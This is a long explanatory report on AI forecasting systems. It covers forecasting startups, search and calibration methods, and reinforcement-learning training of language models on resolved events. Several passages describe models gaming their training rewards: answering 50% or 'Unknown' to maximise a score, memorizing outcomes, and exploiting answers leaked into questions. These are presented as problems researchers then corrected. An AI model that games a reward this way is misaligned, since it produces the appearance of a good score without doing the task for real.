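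**Preseen**, in San Francisco, mainly forecasts political and economic events that move markets. Customers submit a question with a deadline and get a probability about fifteen minutes later, which the system then keeps updating. The fullest account of the company is *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026), written by the investor who led its first large funding round. Agarwal says that Preseen is running pilots with a financial data company, a large asset manager and some of the world's biggest hedge funds. Its co-founder Venia Veselovsky spent months building software that collects unusual data, including satellite images, government purchasing records, diplomatic flights and enrolments at international schools.

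Agarwal argues that this data and its growing record of past forecasts give Preseen an advantage over a general-purpose model. Agarwal also says that the other founder, Theo Summer, built a forecasting tool in 2022 and abandoned it because the AI model made too many mathematical errors. In 2025 Summer built "the same thing again" and won a Metaculus tournament. But if the idea had not changed, much of the improvement presumably came from better models, which Preseen's competitors can use too.

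**Cassi** competes with these companies in public tournaments. Its bot was fourth in the Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026, one place ahead of Mantic's, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

**Sooth Labs**, founded by former Meta employees, plans to build its own AI models to help businesses forecast political and market events. Its backers include Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

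The investment firm **Bridgewater** wants forecasts for its own use. It has run a forecasting contest with Metaculus, with a $25,000 prize according to EA Forum's *Metaculus* page. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* counts it among the hedge funds that keep trying to hire superforecasters. Bridgewater has also built an AI forecaster and published a technical report on it. The startup Lightning Rod has published research papers on how it trains forecasting models.

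Other companies publish their results more readily than their methods. Agarwal presents Preseen's public scores as the only evidence that matters, and they may be enough for a buyer who wants accurate answers to tournament-style questions. But researchers can't determine from a score whether a system's accuracy comes mainly from its data, its training or the underlying model. That requires removing one part at a time and retesting the system, which only the company can do while the system stays private.

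### How the sums compare

Mantic raised $4 million in August 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). On 18 September 2026 it announced another $25 million, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article written by an AI agent on a Russian-language site. The investors included Microsoft's venture fund, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab and the trading firm DRW. If the second figure is right, Mantic has raised about three times what Coefficient Giving planned to spend on its whole call.

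Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) reported in April that Sooth Labs was raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million. The $50 million is the figure to compare with grants, because a valuation is an estimate of a company's worth, not money it can spend.

Charities may still have spent more on forecasting than investors have put into these startups, if the critic's estimate of nearly $100 million is close, but that total includes years of work on human forecasting. Investors have put far more into prediction markets than into AI forecasters. The critic notes that the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars.

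A dollar of grant money can also do more for the public than a dollar of investment. The $356,000 grant to FutureSearch was meant to produce research that anyone could use, whereas a startup has good reason to keep its best methods secret and must spend some of its money finding customers.

Charities have little reason to pay for another accurate forecaster of market events when hedge funds are already testing several. They have more reason to fund public tests, and to fund forecasts for people who would benefit from them but won't pay.

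## How a forecasting system turns a question into a probability

In the spring of 2025, Metaculus asked forecasting bots whether the reference website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July. In January, President Trump had ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) follows one system through five separate runs on this question. The five forecasts averaged 57%, and the website did not make the change.

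That system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, keeps a written summary of its evidence and revises it after every search. Metaculus's template bots are much simpler, and all use the same prompt so that Metaculus can compare the models behind them. In Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, ten AI agents, which are models that choose their own searches, research a question separately. A supervisor model then tries to settle their disagreements.

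*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) places forecasting systems on a single scale. At one end, a model can only read its prompt and answer. Further along, it can search, use other tools and decide what to do next based on what it has found.

| | Template bot | AIA Forecaster | Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | One search, before the model forecasts | Each agent chooses its own searches | Up to ten steps, each chosen in light of the last |
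| Forecasts per question | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Combination | Simple aggregate | Average, unless the supervisor is highly confident in a revision | Average |
| Adjustment | None | Platt scaling | Each forecast kept between 2% and 98% |

### Reading the question

A system starts with the question's title, some background and the resolution rules, which define what counts as a yes. From these it has to work out what to look for. The WorldAtlas question, for example, is about the maps on one website, so the US government's name for the water matters only if it influences the people who run that site.

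Later steps rarely correct a mistake made here. Metaculus reports that a units bug made the open-source bot nostreambot lose 80 points on one question, about four times what the winner of the spring 2026 tournament gained on an average question. Other bots have wrongly treated an open question as already settled and submitted near-certain forecasts.

To prevent that second mistake, the template prompt, reproduced in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, includes a statement that the resolution criteria "have not yet been satisfied". GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, takes screenshots of the web pages linked in the rules and has a model read them.

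Some systems, including Mantic's, then split the question. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes another, which researches a few angles in parallel. For the WorldAtlas question, the angles might be whether the editors want to use the new name, how they make their maps and how often they replace them.

Splitting a question into parts helps only if the parts include the factor that decides the outcome. A system that multiplies the parts' probabilities must also estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier parts have happened. If the editors have a 60% chance of adopting the name, and a 50% chance of replacing the maps in time once they have adopted it, the chance of both is 30%. A system that instead multiplies by how often the site replaces maps in an ordinary year could be far off.

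### Finding and filtering the evidence

The template bot searches once and gives its model a summary of the news. If the summary leaves out something important, the model cannot search for it. The AIA Forecaster's agents read the results of each search before choosing the next one.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of search with ablations, tests that remove or replace one part of a system and score what remains. On ForecastBench questions about events that had already happened, the Brier score was 0.1230 without search. It improved to 0.1174 when a fixed procedure ran three searches in advance, and to 0.1140 when the agents chose their own searches. With a different search provider, the fixed procedure scored 0.1217, hardly better than no search.

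Search mattered far more on 64 prediction-market questions that the system answered before anyone knew the outcome. It scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. The second score is worse than forecasting 50% every time, so without search the model must have often been confidently wrong. Its knowledge had stopped more than a year earlier. The sample is small, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

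Missing a single news story can leave a forecast out of date. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, and the market price for a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%. A bot working from the previous day's news would have had no reason to raise its forecast.

Market prices can replace some of this research, because traders have already read the news. Without search, showing the model the market price improved its score on 76 market questions from 0.116 to 0.103 (lower is better). But the price alone scored 0.096, so the model's adjustments made the forecast worse. With both search and the price, the system scored 0.075.

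The system also has to discard most of what it finds, because irrelevant text can distract a model. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster shows its main model up to ten short extracts per search and saves the full pages as files. The main model picks the promising pages, and a cheaper model summarises them.

Filtering by date is difficult because websites update old pages. Alur and colleagues asked a search service for information about a company's shares as of July 2024 and got a price from July 2025, which the service had copied from a live display on the page. In a backtest, this gives the forecasting system information from after the forecast date. Strict filters can also discard usable results. Murphy's filter threw out 577 of the 1,931 results that a second model judged free of later information.

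Some questions are better answered without the language model. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster uses a simple statistical estimate for questions from one economic database, because Murphy found that the language model struggled with the raw figures. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

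### Weighing the evidence

Before giving a probability, the template bot's model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to a no, and one that leads to a yes. The prompt also includes a statement that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Writing both scenarios makes the model's reasoning cover both answers, but a vivid scenario can easily seem more likely than it is.

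Base rates go wrong when the past cases aren't really comparable. Murphy gives the steps of one run on the WorldAtlas question:

| Step | What the system found | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 50% |
| 1 | Attempts to rename places usually fail; base rate under 1% | 5% |
| 2 | Trump has signed the order, and Google Maps has changed its label | 65% |
| 3–8 | Several inconclusive searches | 65% |
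| 9 | WorldAtlas uses fixed map images | 65% |
| 10 | Sites with fixed images take one to three years to update them | 28% |

The base rate in step 1 came from the wrong comparison, because most attempts to rename a place don't begin with a presidential order that Google then follows. The base rate in step 10 was for how quickly a website updates its maps, which was the subject of the question. The system found the crucial fact one step before it changed its forecast. In the other four runs, it did not treat that fact as important, and its forecasts averaged about 64%.

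After each step the system updates what Murphy calls a belief state, which contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Murphy tested the belief state on 400 ForecastBench questions using the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √average Brier score). Higher is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. Adding the belief state raised the index by 3.0 points with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. It lowered the index by 0.4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which may be noise.

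Most of the gain came on market questions, where the prompt included the market price. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 on these without a belief state and 84.2 with one, while copying the market price would have scored 81.5. The written belief state may therefore help partly by keeping the model from moving away from a good starting estimate.

A good summary might also make earlier search results unnecessary. Murphy tested this by deleting all of them and keeping only the belief state and the newest result. On 92 questions with complete results, this version scored 75.1, compared with 72.7 for the version with the full history. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that deleting the earlier results made the forecasts worse.

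Despite the system's name, the model writes each new probability directly instead of calculating it with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Murphy also tried a method closer to the formula. For each search result, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical it would be if the answer were yes and how typical if it were no, and the ratio of the ratings determined how far the forecast moved. The best version scored 65.7 on 80 questions, against 70.4 for the model's own revisions. Search results often repeat one another, so counting each as new evidence overstates the evidence. Murphy reduced the weight on each result to allow for this, but the formula still scored lower.

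### Combining several forecasts

A system can give quite different answers to the same question, depending on which searches it happens to run. Alur and colleagues found that a single forecast from the AIA Forecaster's agents scored 0.1182 on average, and that taking the mean of ten improved the score to 0.1140. The median did about as well. On a larger set of market questions, most of the improvement came from the first five forecasts.

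As with human crowds, averaging cancels only the errors that the forecasts don't share. Suppose each of n forecasts has errors that average zero, with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average forecast's error is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are uncorrelated, ρ is 0 and averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance to a tenth of a single forecast's. If ρ is 0.5, averaging ten forecasts leaves 55% of the variance, and averaging a million still leaves about 50%.

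On the WorldAtlas question, the average forecast of 57% had a squared error of 0.32, compared with an average of about 0.36 for the individual runs. Averaging helped a little, but most of the error was common to four of the five runs.

The template bot's five forecasts all use the same news summary, so any information missing from the summary is missing from all five. The AIA Forecaster's agents search separately, so their errors are more likely to differ, but they still use the same model and share its tendencies. Nostreambot combines models from several companies and includes Grok because Grok's forecasts are less correlated with those of the other models.

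Combining varied forecasts does not help if the forecasters are bad. When Metaculus combined the best bots from its spring 2026 tournament, combinations of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger ones did worse as Metaculus added weaker bots.

Averaging also ignores the reasons behind the forecasts. If only one of five runs finds that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, someone should check whether that is true. One way to use these reasons is to have another model read all the forecasts and give its own answer. In Alur and colleagues' tests, this scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

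The AIA Forecaster's supervisor lists the points on which the agents disagree, runs searches to settle them and proposes a revised forecast. The system uses the revision only if the supervisor rates its confidence as high, and otherwise keeps the average of the agents' forecasts. This method scored 0.1125.

That is only 0.0015 better than the average, and the evidence for it is weak. Alur and colleagues report the score of a single forecast as 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another, so their measurements can vary by more than the supervisor's lead. In preliminary tests, Murphy found a similar supervisor worse than averaging.

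Less is public about Cassi's bot. According to Murphy, the version on ForecastBench searches the web, uses tools and receives the crowd's estimate on market questions. The entry is named "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests that it combines several forecasts and adjusts them using the crowd's estimate.

### Correcting calibration and capping extremes

Language models often hedge their forecasts. When OpenAI's o3 was asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later, it estimated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Alur and colleagues suspect that models become this cautious when developers train them on human ratings of their answers. Changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

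Platt scaling corrects the numbers afterwards:

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b

Here p is the original forecast, p′ is the corrected one and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. If a is greater than 1, forecasts move away from 50%. If b is not zero, they all shift towards yes or no, which helps if a system tends to overestimate the probability of yes.

Suppose a = 1.5 and b = 0. A forecast of 0.70 means odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Multiplying the logarithm of the odds by 1.5 is the same as raising the odds to the power 1.5, which gives 3.56. Converting these odds back to a probability gives 3.56/4.56, or 0.78. The same calculation turns 0.30 into 0.22 and leaves 0.50 unchanged.

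The AIA Forecaster sets a to √3, about 1.73, and b to 0. Alur and colleagues took the value of a from earlier theoretical work so that they could not tune it to their test questions. This correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger gain than averaging had produced. When they fitted the correction on a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, so a correction learned on one set may not suit another.

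Platt scaling adjusts a wrong forecast the same way as an overly cautious one. It would have moved the WorldAtlas forecast from 57% to 62%, raising its squared error from 0.32 to 0.38. Its benefit also seems to depend on the model. Metaculus found that it improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in two earlier tournaments, but Murphy found no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A builder who switches models should check whether the old correction still helps.

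The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster caps how extreme its forecasts can be. It keeps them between 2% and 98%, or between 5% and 95% when a run reaches its limit without submitting an answer. The AIA Forecaster's correction has the opposite effect and would turn o3's 97% for Cielo into 99.8%.

Whether to limit forecasts to between 2% and 98% depends on how often the system is badly wrong. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, multiplied by 100. Going from 98% to 99.8% gains 1.8 points if the event happens and loses 230 if it doesn't, so it raises the expected score only if such forecasts fail less than about once in 130 times. A bot that sometimes mixes up units or misreads an open question may well fail more often than that. But a 2% minimum makes the system useless for comparing the risks of rare disasters.

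### What bot makers report

Ablations cover only a few systems, so Metaculus also asks the people who enter its tournaments how they built their bots. In fall 2025, 39 bot makers answered the survey, including 29 prize winners. Bots with more research sources tended to score higher. Winners' bots made a median of about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for non-winners' bots. Among the winners, those who capped their forecasts did better.

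The spring 2026 survey, reported in Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, mostly did not replicate these results. The table shows correlations with tournament score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Capping forecasts | 0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 (winners only) | 0.02 |
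| Hours spent building the bot | 0.08 | 0.32 |

In the spring, bots that made more model calls still did slightly better (a correlation of 0.20), but those that averaged several forecasts did slightly worse (−0.19), as did those that used code to push forecasts towards the extremes (−0.30). The strongest correlation, 0.42, was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast. Metaculus tested 33 features, and four passed the usual threshold for significance. One or two would be expected to pass by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

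The two surveys aren't directly comparable. Some of the fall figures cover only prize winners, while the spring ones cover all 42 bots in the survey that answered at least 100 questions. The fall figure for research sources also uses the total score, which rewards a bot for answering more questions, whereas the spring analysis uses the average. A careful builder might both add sources and leave fewer questions unanswered, so part of the higher total that seems to come from the sources would come from answering more questions.

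Even a correlation that appeared every season wouldn't show what caused the better scores. Makers with more money can afford more model calls, better models and more sources all at once. Prize winners had to answer the survey and others didn't, so winners made up 62% of the makers in the spring analysis, compared with 28% of all participating makers. The survey also recorded whether makers used a technique, but not how well they used it. Averaging, for example, looks mildly harmful in the spring survey, although it helped in both Alur and colleagues' and Murphy's direct tests.

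Metaculus's template bots allow a better test because Metaculus can change one part and keep the rest the same. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and the higher setting did better for all eight. Eleven bots that shared a model but used different search setups, including one with no search, finished too close together for Metaculus to say which was best.

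## Training models on events that have been decided

A scaffold improves a model's forecasts without changing the model, but developers can also train the model itself. They have it forecast thousands of events whose outcomes they can already look up, then adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to favour the reasoning that led to better forecasts. This training by trial and reward is called reinforcement learning. It works very well for mathematics and coding, where a program can check whether an answer is right. A forecast is harder to check because it is a probability, and the outcome is only a single yes or no.

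### How the training works

One training question asks whether the Trump administration will announce, before 1 March 2026, that it is suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian imports. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, give the model only news articles published by 15 January. They work mostly at the startup Lightning Rod, whose basic procedure appears in Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*:

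1. A program writes a question from news published before a cutoff date, about something that later news should settle.
2. The model in training reads the question and some of the earlier news, reasons in writing and states a probability. It makes several separate attempts, usually four or eight.
3. Another AI model reads the later news and records whether the event happened. It has no access to the forecasts.
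4. A proper scoring rule turns each attempt's probability into a reward.
5. The training program compares each reward with the average for that question. It then adjusts the weights to make the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

Suppose three attempts put the chance of a tariff announcement at 10%, 20% and 40%, and no announcement comes. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the attempts receive −0.01, −0.04 and −0.16, which average −0.07. The program reinforces the first two attempts because they scored above the average, and discourages the third because it scored below. Nobody grades the reasoning, so an attempt that reached 10% for a bad reason gets as much reinforcement as one that reached it for a good reason.

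Developers can train a model on past events without waiting for outcomes. But the model's original training data must end before those events, or the model may reproduce outcomes from that data instead of forecasting them.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, avoid this problem by training on events that are still undecided. Each evening their system has the model search the web and forecast events due the next day. The following evening it looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model's weights. It collects about 2,000 candidate questions a day and keeps 500. A typical question asks whether the day's highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. Three open models improved over successive rounds. Finnveden had proposed much the same method for predicting the next day's news. As he expected, the model gets no practice at forecasting events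 months away.

### Writing questions from the news

People have written too few questions for training on this scale, so developers generate more. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a generated set used to train OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion weights. One AI model wrote up to three questions from each news article, and another checked them. Most of the answers are names or places instead of yes or no. One sample question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko).

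| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write questions from 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| Remove questions that are unclear or that the article doesn't settle | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Remove wording that gives away the answer | 150,500 |
| Remove unsuitable answers, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| Keep only events decided since January 2024 | 52,183 |

Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer before editing. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed.

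Chandak and colleagues write questions from articles that report the outcome, whereas Future-as-Label writes them from earlier news. The difference matters most for yes-or-no questions. Newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't, so questions written from reports of outcomes could teach a model to say yes too often. The set that includes the tariff question was written from earlier news, and only 27% of its training questions resolved yes.

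### Why one outcome teaches so little

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% is better than one of 60%. But 30% of the time the event doesn't happen, and training then rewards the 60% forecast more. The 70% forecast's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes about 340 such questions for the expected advantage to be twice the standard error of the measured average.

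Levy tested the effect of this noise with school mathematics problems whose answers were between 25 and 75. In one version, Levy rewarded the model for getting close to the right answer. In another, Levy treated the right answer as a percentage chance, used it to draw a random outcome of 0 or 100, and rewarded closeness to that outcome. The model got about 75% of the problems right in the first version and about 65% in the second. It got 67.5% right when Levy rewarded it only for using the correct format, so training on the random outcomes was worse than not rewarding accuracy at all.

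Levy's attempt to train on real outcomes also failed, because the models learned to answer 50% to every question. Levy then trained on current prices from 512 prediction markets instead. After this training, the forecasts of a model with 1.5 billion weights were closer to market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Prices are less noisy targets than outcomes, but training a model to match them teaches it to imitate the market rather than beat it.

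Training on outcomes alone can work if there are enough of them. The successful projects below mostly used between 5,000 and 110,000 questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and reached a Brier score of 0.199. Adding 100,000 generated questions and combining seven forecasts improved the score only to 0.190. They used each question once, because repeating questions made the model memorize the outcomes. Chandak and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion weights kept improving as they added questions, up to their full set.

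Developers can also train on open-ended questions, which are harder to get right by luck. Chandak and colleagues argue that a model that reasons badly will often still get a yes-or-no question right, but will seldom give the right name when asked who will become prime minister. However, training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final training mix included 2,000 of those as well.

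On open-ended questions, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time when the Brier score was its only reward. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, has an expected reward only 0.01 higher than that of answering "Unknown" this way. Chandak and colleagues added a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, which raises the guess's expected advantage to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still earns the highest expected reward by reporting its actual confidence.

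### How a common training method causes overconfidence

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward for a question from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of that question's rewards. The division keeps the size of the updates steady, but *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that it also makes forecasts overconfident.

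Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7 and the model forecasts q. With a Brier reward, the model earns −(1 − q)² if the event happens, so raising q slightly increases the reward at a rate of 2(1 − q). If the event doesn't happen, the reward is −q² and the rate is −2q. The average push on the forecast is therefore

0.7 × 2(1 − q) − 0.3 × 2q = 1.4 − 2q

This is positive below 0.7, negative above it and zero at 0.7, so training moves the forecast towards the true chance.

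Now suppose the attempts are close together, with a small standard deviation s around q. Their rewards have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − q)s if the event happens and about 2qs if it doesn't. Dividing by these amounts turns the two rates into 1/s and −1/s, and the average push becomes

0.7 × 1/s − 0.3 × 1/s = 0.4/s

The push now depends on q only through the spread, and it is always upwards, so the forecast drifts to 100%. If the true chance were 0.3, the push would be −0.4/s and the forecast would drift to 0%. The logarithmic score gives the same result.

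The division removes the extra penalty for confident mistakes. At a forecast of 90%, a failure should lower the forecast nine times as much as a success raises it. After the division, each moves the forecast by the same amount, so it rises overall because successes are more common.

This simple calculation agrees with Bereket and Leskovec's more general formula, which weights each outcome by the inverse of its reward spread. The simple calculation holds only when the attempts are close together. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulations, the division did little harm while forecasts were widely scattered, but the bias grew as the forecasts converged.

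Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial questions whose probabilities were known. With the division, the model gave the highest available probability to every event likelier than 50% and the lowest to every event less likely than that. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. They then used results from real experiments to train a language model to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without. Both versions were on the right side of 50% about equally often, so a developer who checked only that would miss the problem.

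The same pattern appears in news forecasting. When Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. When they left out the division by the standard deviation, the share was 7.9%. The model trained with standard GRPO gave a probability of exactly zero that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference.

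The simplest remedy is to subtract the average without dividing. Bereket and Leskovec also got good calibration from two other methods, one that compares each attempt with the average of the rest and one that trains a separate model to estimate the expected reward. But leaving out the division can make training less stable. In the 2025 study, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both.

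Levy's experiments kept the division, which Levy now says weakens their results on training from outcomes. The division may explain why random outcomes damaged the mathematics answers, since it would have pushed them towards 0 or 100, but it doesn't obviously explain why the forecasting models settled on 50%.

The choice between proper scoring rules matters less. Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with five different rules on the same 7,076 questions. The Brier reward gave a Brier score of 0.1648 and the logarithmic reward 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 before training. The logarithmic reward gave slightly better calibration.

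### What the trained models achieved

Mantic, the London forecasting company, describes its work on gpt-oss-120b in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) went further and trained a model to do its own searches. OpenForecaster's scores in the table come from a later test in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026). The projects used different test questions, so only scores within a row are comparable.

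| Project | Model trained | Training data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-as-Label | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 questions | Brier score, 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| OpenForecaster | Qwen3-8B | About 54,000 questions | Brier score, 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions | 0.185 | 0.157 |
| Mantic | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 questions | Metaculus baseline score (higher is better) | 38.6 | 45.8 |
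| AlphaBet | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events, 3,965 forecasting tasks | Brier score out of 2, 230 events | 0.731 | 0.626 |

The Future-as-Label model also beat Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family with seven times as many weights, which scored 0.211 without special training. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the smaller model before training improved its score only to 0.239, so training helped much more than averaging. But before training, the smaller model was hardly better than answering 50% every time, so there were easy gains to make.

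On its own test of 302 open-ended questions, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times its size that had not been trained for forecasting. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though less accurate than some other large models.

On Mantic's scale, answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved yes in the previous tournament, scores 22.3. Training raised gpt-oss-120b slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the strongest general models. Training added 7 points when the model had Mantic's research and forecasting tools, but only 3 without them. The best combination of five forecasts included two from the trained model, because its errors differed from those of the general models.

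Some of the improvement in Mantic's model may come from having learned how the test questions turned out. Those questions came from the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so the model trained on news from after the test outcomes were known, though not on the test questions themselves.

Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet only on events that closed before its test period began. The model searches an archive of dated news, reads articles and runs calculations before it forecasts. It forecasts most events at several dates, so it can learn from one outcome how to forecast with different amounts of information. Training on several dates per event gave a score of 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a single date (lower is better), and the improvement was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. AlphaBet did about as well as Claude Sonnet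 4.6, which scored 0.624, but worse than market prices.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from finding better evidence or from using it better. When they gave the untrained model the articles AlphaBet had found, its score improved by 0.016. AlphaBet scored about 0.06 better than the untrained model when both read the same articles. It was still 0.035 better with no articles, so part of what it learned was probably a better general sense of how likely events are.

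The same study suggests that one project's training method may not work as well in another setting. Training GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, which supplies the articles in advance, made its score on the AlphaBet test slightly worse, from 0.731 to 0.765 (lower is better), although it helped on another test. The trained model made fewer searches and page requests than the untrained one.

### Training a model or correcting its forecasts

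If training mainly fixes miscalibration, a correction applied afterwards might work as well and need less computation. Platt scaling adjusts every forecast with one formula, and isotonic regression uses a rising step-shaped curve. Both apply the same adjustment whatever the subject, so they can't correct a model that is too confident about elections but too cautious about court cases.

Dai and colleagues built a Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a language model with about 1 billion weights that takes a question and another model's forecast and returns a distribution over possible probabilities. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the width shows how uncertain the calibrator is about it. Two distributions can both average 60% while one is much narrower, and the calibrator can't learn the right width from outcomes alone. So they also trained it on how much human forecasters disagreed, or how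 much market prices moved. They used 7,824 decided questions in all.

The table gives Brier scores on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a market not used to train the calibrator. The outcome-trained version of the 32B model is Future-as-Label, and the outcome-trained version of the 8B model is OpenForecaster.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | Qwen3-8B, Kalshi |
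|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.158 | 0.185 | 0.238 | 0.258 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.151 | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.244 | 0.258 |
| Outcome-trained model | 0.137 | 0.157 | 0.258 | 0.244 |
| Untrained model plus calibrator | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.235 |
| Outcome-trained model plus calibrator | 0.132 | 0.136 | not reported | not reported |

On the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, isotonic regression did as well as Future-as-Label's training and better than OpenForecaster's. Once isotonic regression was applied, outcome training improved the Brier score by only 0.001, which is within the noise. Outcome training also made the models slightly better at separating more likely events from less likely ones.

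The corrections had an advantage in this comparison because Dai and colleagues fitted them on questions from the same two platforms, while the trained models learned mostly from generated news questions. On Kalshi, Platt scaling and isotonic regression no longer helped and sometimes made forecasts worse, but the calibrator still improved both models. Future-as-Label's training made its model worse than answering 50% every time, while OpenForecaster's training improved its model.

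A calibrator is also useful when developers can't change a model's weights. It improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 (lower is better). The calibrator scored 0.140 without a first forecast to correct, so even a very small model can get a respectable score by learning which kinds of question usually resolve yes.

AlphaBet shows that training can make a model search better, which correcting the final number cannot do. But better searching accounted for only a small part of AlphaBet's gain. A fair test would compare training and correction using the same model, questions and computing budget, and none of these studies does that.

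### Calibration on other tasks

Forecasting training can improve calibration on questions that aren't about the future. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on one set of factual questions and two sets of difficult academic ones, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely after the training on all three. A developer could use this to reduce false answers, for instance by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with less than 10% confidence. These tests differed from the training mainly in subject, since the model had already learned to give a short answer with a confidence level.

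OpenForecaster also became more consistent on questions about events as far ahead as 2028. Its probabilities for related events contradicted each other less often, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

Better calibration does not always carry over, even from one set of forecasting questions to another. On Kalshi questions, OpenForecaster's average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 0.116 before training to 0.093 after, but Future-as-Label's rose from 0.097 to 0.159.

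## Testing on past events and the problem of leaked answers

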